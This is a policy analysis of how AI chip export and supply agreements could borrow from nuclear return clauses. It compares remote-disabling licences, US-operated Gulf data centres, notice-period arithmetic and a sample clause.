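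Chip supply agreements should not copy the draft treaty's procedure for inspecting suspected sites. Under the treaty, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them all of the agency's data. It would be simpler for a supply agreement to let the supplier start an inspection alone and have someone review afterwards whether it was justified.

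### Chips that need permission to run

Chips are much easier to return than a reactor. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, which workers can unplug and ship without radiation shielding. But the recipient still has to let the workers in, and the nuclear cases suggest that it may refuse. Disabling the chips remotely could remove the need for the recipient's cooperation.

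There are two ways to do it. A chip could shut down when it receives an order, but its owner could defeat this by disconnecting it from the network. Alternatively, the chip could stop unless it keeps receiving permission, in which case disconnecting it only makes it stop sooner. Most serious proposals take this second approach, with a licence that works roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority.
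2. If the authority is satisfied that the owner is complying, it signs a licence that contains this number and allows a set amount of computing. The number stops the owner from reusing an old licence.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built permanently into its circuits.
4. A counter reduces the allowance as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of these checks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. Each check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. A less severe proposal from RAND, a US research institute, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance.

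Some of the parts already exist. The H100 has counters that track how many operations it performs. It also checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and can prove to a remote computer which software it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later by buying a licence. However, the H100's counters are debugging tools that an owner can access through the chip's software, and no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists.

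Ansari therefore rates off-switches and expiring licences as still needing research and development. One estimate in the review is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, these chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about adding controls to chips already in use, which they think could take one to two years if someone is already tracking the chips.

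An expiring licence would put the supplier in a much stronger position than a right of return. To enforce a return, the United States has to get a government to hand something over, but it can end a licence by not renewing it, much as it kept India from reprocessing the Tarapur fuel by withholding consent. The recipient could keep the chips, but they would be of little use. Physical return or destruction would still be useful as a second step, because an owner with enough time and a good laboratory might find a way to get the chips working again.

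### Objections to remote disabling

A system that lets Washington turn off a data centre is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who knocked its servers offline could stop every licensed chip in the world as their licences expired. Longer licences reduce the second risk but give a violator more time before its chips stop working. Similar technology has proved vulnerable. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect sensitive computations even from a computer's owner.

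Manufacturers could also deliver chips with the controls already sabotaged. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

This is useful against someone who wants to build a secret data centre, which takes thousands of chips. It does little against someone who wants to steal a model, because one compromised device may be enough, and the test would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Remote disabling is therefore better for controlling computing power than for protecting model weights.

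Remote disabling raises a sovereignty objection that better engineering would not remove. A government that builds its hospitals, banks and ministries around AI would be letting another government switch them off. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disabling. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Each added veto would protect buyers from abuse but make it harder to disable the chips of a real violator that has allies.

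China has the most reason for distrust, because it would expect to be the target. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and a physical security device is harder to check for hidden flaws than a published formula. They suggest, as one option, giving each chip two control processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. This would stop either side from secretly permitting a forbidden use, but it would also seem to let either side shut the chip down by making its own processor's output differ.

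China might accept a reciprocal arrangement more readily than a supply agreement, in which only the supplier holds a switch. Scher and colleagues mention that US and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, but leave this out of their treaty text. China also has a growing chip industry, so it could refuse a supply agreement's terms and still buy some chips at home.

Other buyers could also turn to China. CSET warns that slow or burdensome US conditions favour Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, which offer simpler terms. The number of sales the United States would lose depends on the quality of the Chinese alternative and on what buyers get in return for accepting an off switch. A country that wants the best chips may accept an expiring licence if the supplier promises to renew it except on a few stated grounds. It is less likely to accept one that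 a US official can cancel with 90 minutes' notice, as happened to foreign users of two American AI models in June 2026.

### US operators in the Gulf

The United States and its Gulf partners have already tried an arrangement that needs no new hardware, in which an American company runs the computers inside a building that a local company owns. Several data centres in the Gulf work this way. CSET compared four of these deals in October 2025. Two involve G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, and two involve HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns and the crown prince chairs.

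| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs the computing | Published safeguards, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, Emirates, 2024 | G42 | Microsoft | A binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE, Emirates, 2025 | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies (expected) | A general partnership between the governments, with details still under negotiation |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud service; HUMAIN builds the models | None specific to the deal |
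| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None specific to the deal |

Microsoft's deal with G42 has the strongest terms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies promised to obey US export controls and guard against diversion, and a joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter. G42 agreed to screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. If it breaks its promises, it faces financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The companies have not published the text, and the deal appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects.

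Having a US company operate the exported chips can achieve much of what a return clause is meant to achieve. If a customer breaks the rules, an operator such as Microsoft can suspend the account the same day, as cloud companies routinely do for other reasons. Nobody has to ship the chips back or agree on a price for them. If the US company also owns the chips, the arrangement resembles a nuclear fuel lease.

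It works less well if the host government itself breaks the agreement. The government could take over the building and expel the American staff, and the chips would keep working. The same problem would arise if Saudi Arabia nationalised an enrichment plant. CSET warns that a host country's sovereignty over the site may override US influence. An expiring licence would fill this gap, because the chips would soon stop working for the new operator.

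The amount of computing outside American control is also large. Under a preliminary agreement with the Emirates, the United States might allow exports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 400,000 for US companies working there and 100,000 for G42's own systems. Stargate UAE's first phase is supposed to hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and to start operating in 2026. CSET expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and a US right of inspection.

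On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that the Emirati government and approved companies could receive advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that benefit. The department justified the change by citing Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which has much to do with how well the Emirates guard chips.

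The rule also promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks.

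The expected US inspection rights were to be conditions of export licences, so they would not bind a company that needs no licence. The rights would then have to come from somewhere else, such as the terms on which the US government approves the company. The government could presumably withdraw that approval, which would stop new shipments but not affect chips already delivered. An agreement between the two governments would be a firmer basis for the rights.

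Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment as the Emirates, the first Arab country to join the favoured export group (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Nvidia's first shipment to the Saudi company HUMAIN is supposed to be 18,000 GB300 chips, and the companies hope to reach hundreds of thousands within five years. As of October 2025, nobody had disclosed an export licence for the first shipment, and each later shipment would need its own licence. The United States therefore had more legal leverage over Saudi purchases than it now has over Emirati ones, although HUMAIN will own and run the whole system.

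Sites that grow after delivery are another problem. CSET describes how an operator with 100,000 licensed chips could add a few thousand at a time, then more power, then another building, without triggering a new review of the whole site. A clause should therefore base its inspection duties on the total number of chips at a site, regardless of the size of each delivery.

### What a 90-day notice period allows

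Nuclear agreements usually give the recipient time to respond before anything happens. For fuel this is often tolerable, because used fuel does not become more dangerous while diplomats talk. Chips keep working during the talks. Suppose a recipient has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and uses 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

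Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The recipient could therefore complete three training runs of that size, one after another, before its notice expired.

| Notice period | Operations by 100,000 chips | Number of 10²⁶ training runs |
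|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.03 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.24 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| 1 year, as in the 2008 US-India agreement | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 13 |

The comparison has limits. "Most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out in reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Even with the same computing power as Anthropic, a developer would also need good data, skilled staff and many trial runs to match its models. However, backslashN reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. The GB300 is also considerably faster than the chip in the example, so the first phase of Stargate UAE could do more in 90 days than the table shows.

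The same arithmetic applies to expiring licences. A licence that allows 30 days of normal use would let the recipient start and finish a 10²⁶-operation training run after the supplier had decided to stop renewing. A seven-day licence would allow about a quarter of that run, though a run that was already three-quarters complete could still finish.

Returning the chips only prevents the recipient from using them for future computing. If the recipient finishes training a model on day 60 and ships every chip back on day 90, it keeps the weights and can run them on chips from another supplier, using far fewer than training required. A chip clause therefore has to require that computing stop before the parties negotiate over the hardware.

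### A sample clause

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a return clause for chips. Its Executive Council could require a violator to give up AI hardware. A country that wants to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its large groups of chips to a place the council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. Ansari lists other people's related ideas, including Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

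Those proposals are for many countries at once. A version for one supplier and one recipient might read as follows:

1. The supplier may act if the recipient government refuses an inspection for more than 24 hours, fails to investigate missing chips within 14 days, permits a training run that needs consent without obtaining it, takes control of a site from its approved operator, or ends the agreement.
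2. Within 24 hours of written notice, the operator will stop all training on the supplied chips at the sites concerned. It may keep running existing models for hospitals and other essential services on a list agreed in advance, under inspection. The supplier may stop renewing any hardware licences for the remaining chips.
3. The recipient has five days to explain itself. An independent panel then has 30 days to decide whether a breach occurred. The suspension continues in the meantime.
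4. If the panel finds a breach, the recipient has 90 days to return the chips, sell them to a buyer the supplier approves, or destroy them in front of inspectors.
5. The supplier pays the chips' remaining value under a formula set out in the agreement, except for chips owned by whoever committed the breach. If the panel finds no breach, the supplier pays for the lost computing time.
6. These rights last as long as the chips work, even if the agreement ends.

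The triggers are broader than the two in Section 123. A chip clause needs earlier triggers because nothing equivalent to a nuclear test shows that a country has trained a forbidden model.

Under the 24-hour limit, a violator with 100,000 chips would be able to perform at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations after notice. That is enough to improve an existing model but only 3 or 4 percent of a 10²⁶-operation training run. Until expiring licences exist, the limit depends on the site's operator, so it will be most reliable where the operator is an American company.

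The price formula is there to prevent the kind of deadlock over value that the US-India agreement allows. Suppose the chips cost $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price of an H100, and the agreement writes them off evenly over five years. After two years, the supplier would owe:

100,000 × $31,000 × 3/5 ≈ $1.9 billion

Congress might refuse to pay such a sum during a dispute, so the two governments could require buyers and sellers to pay into a fund at each sale. The amount the supplier owes would also shrink quickly, reaching zero after five years, whereas an operating reactor can remain valuable for decades.

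The panel is the main concession to the recipient. It gives the recipient some protection against a supplier that invents a breach for commercial or political reasons, and the supplier's duty to pay for lost computing time makes a false accusation expensive. A supplier could lose before the panel because its evidence is secret intelligence it cannot share. It would still have had 35 days of suspension to look for other evidence, and it could refuse to sell the recipient more chips.
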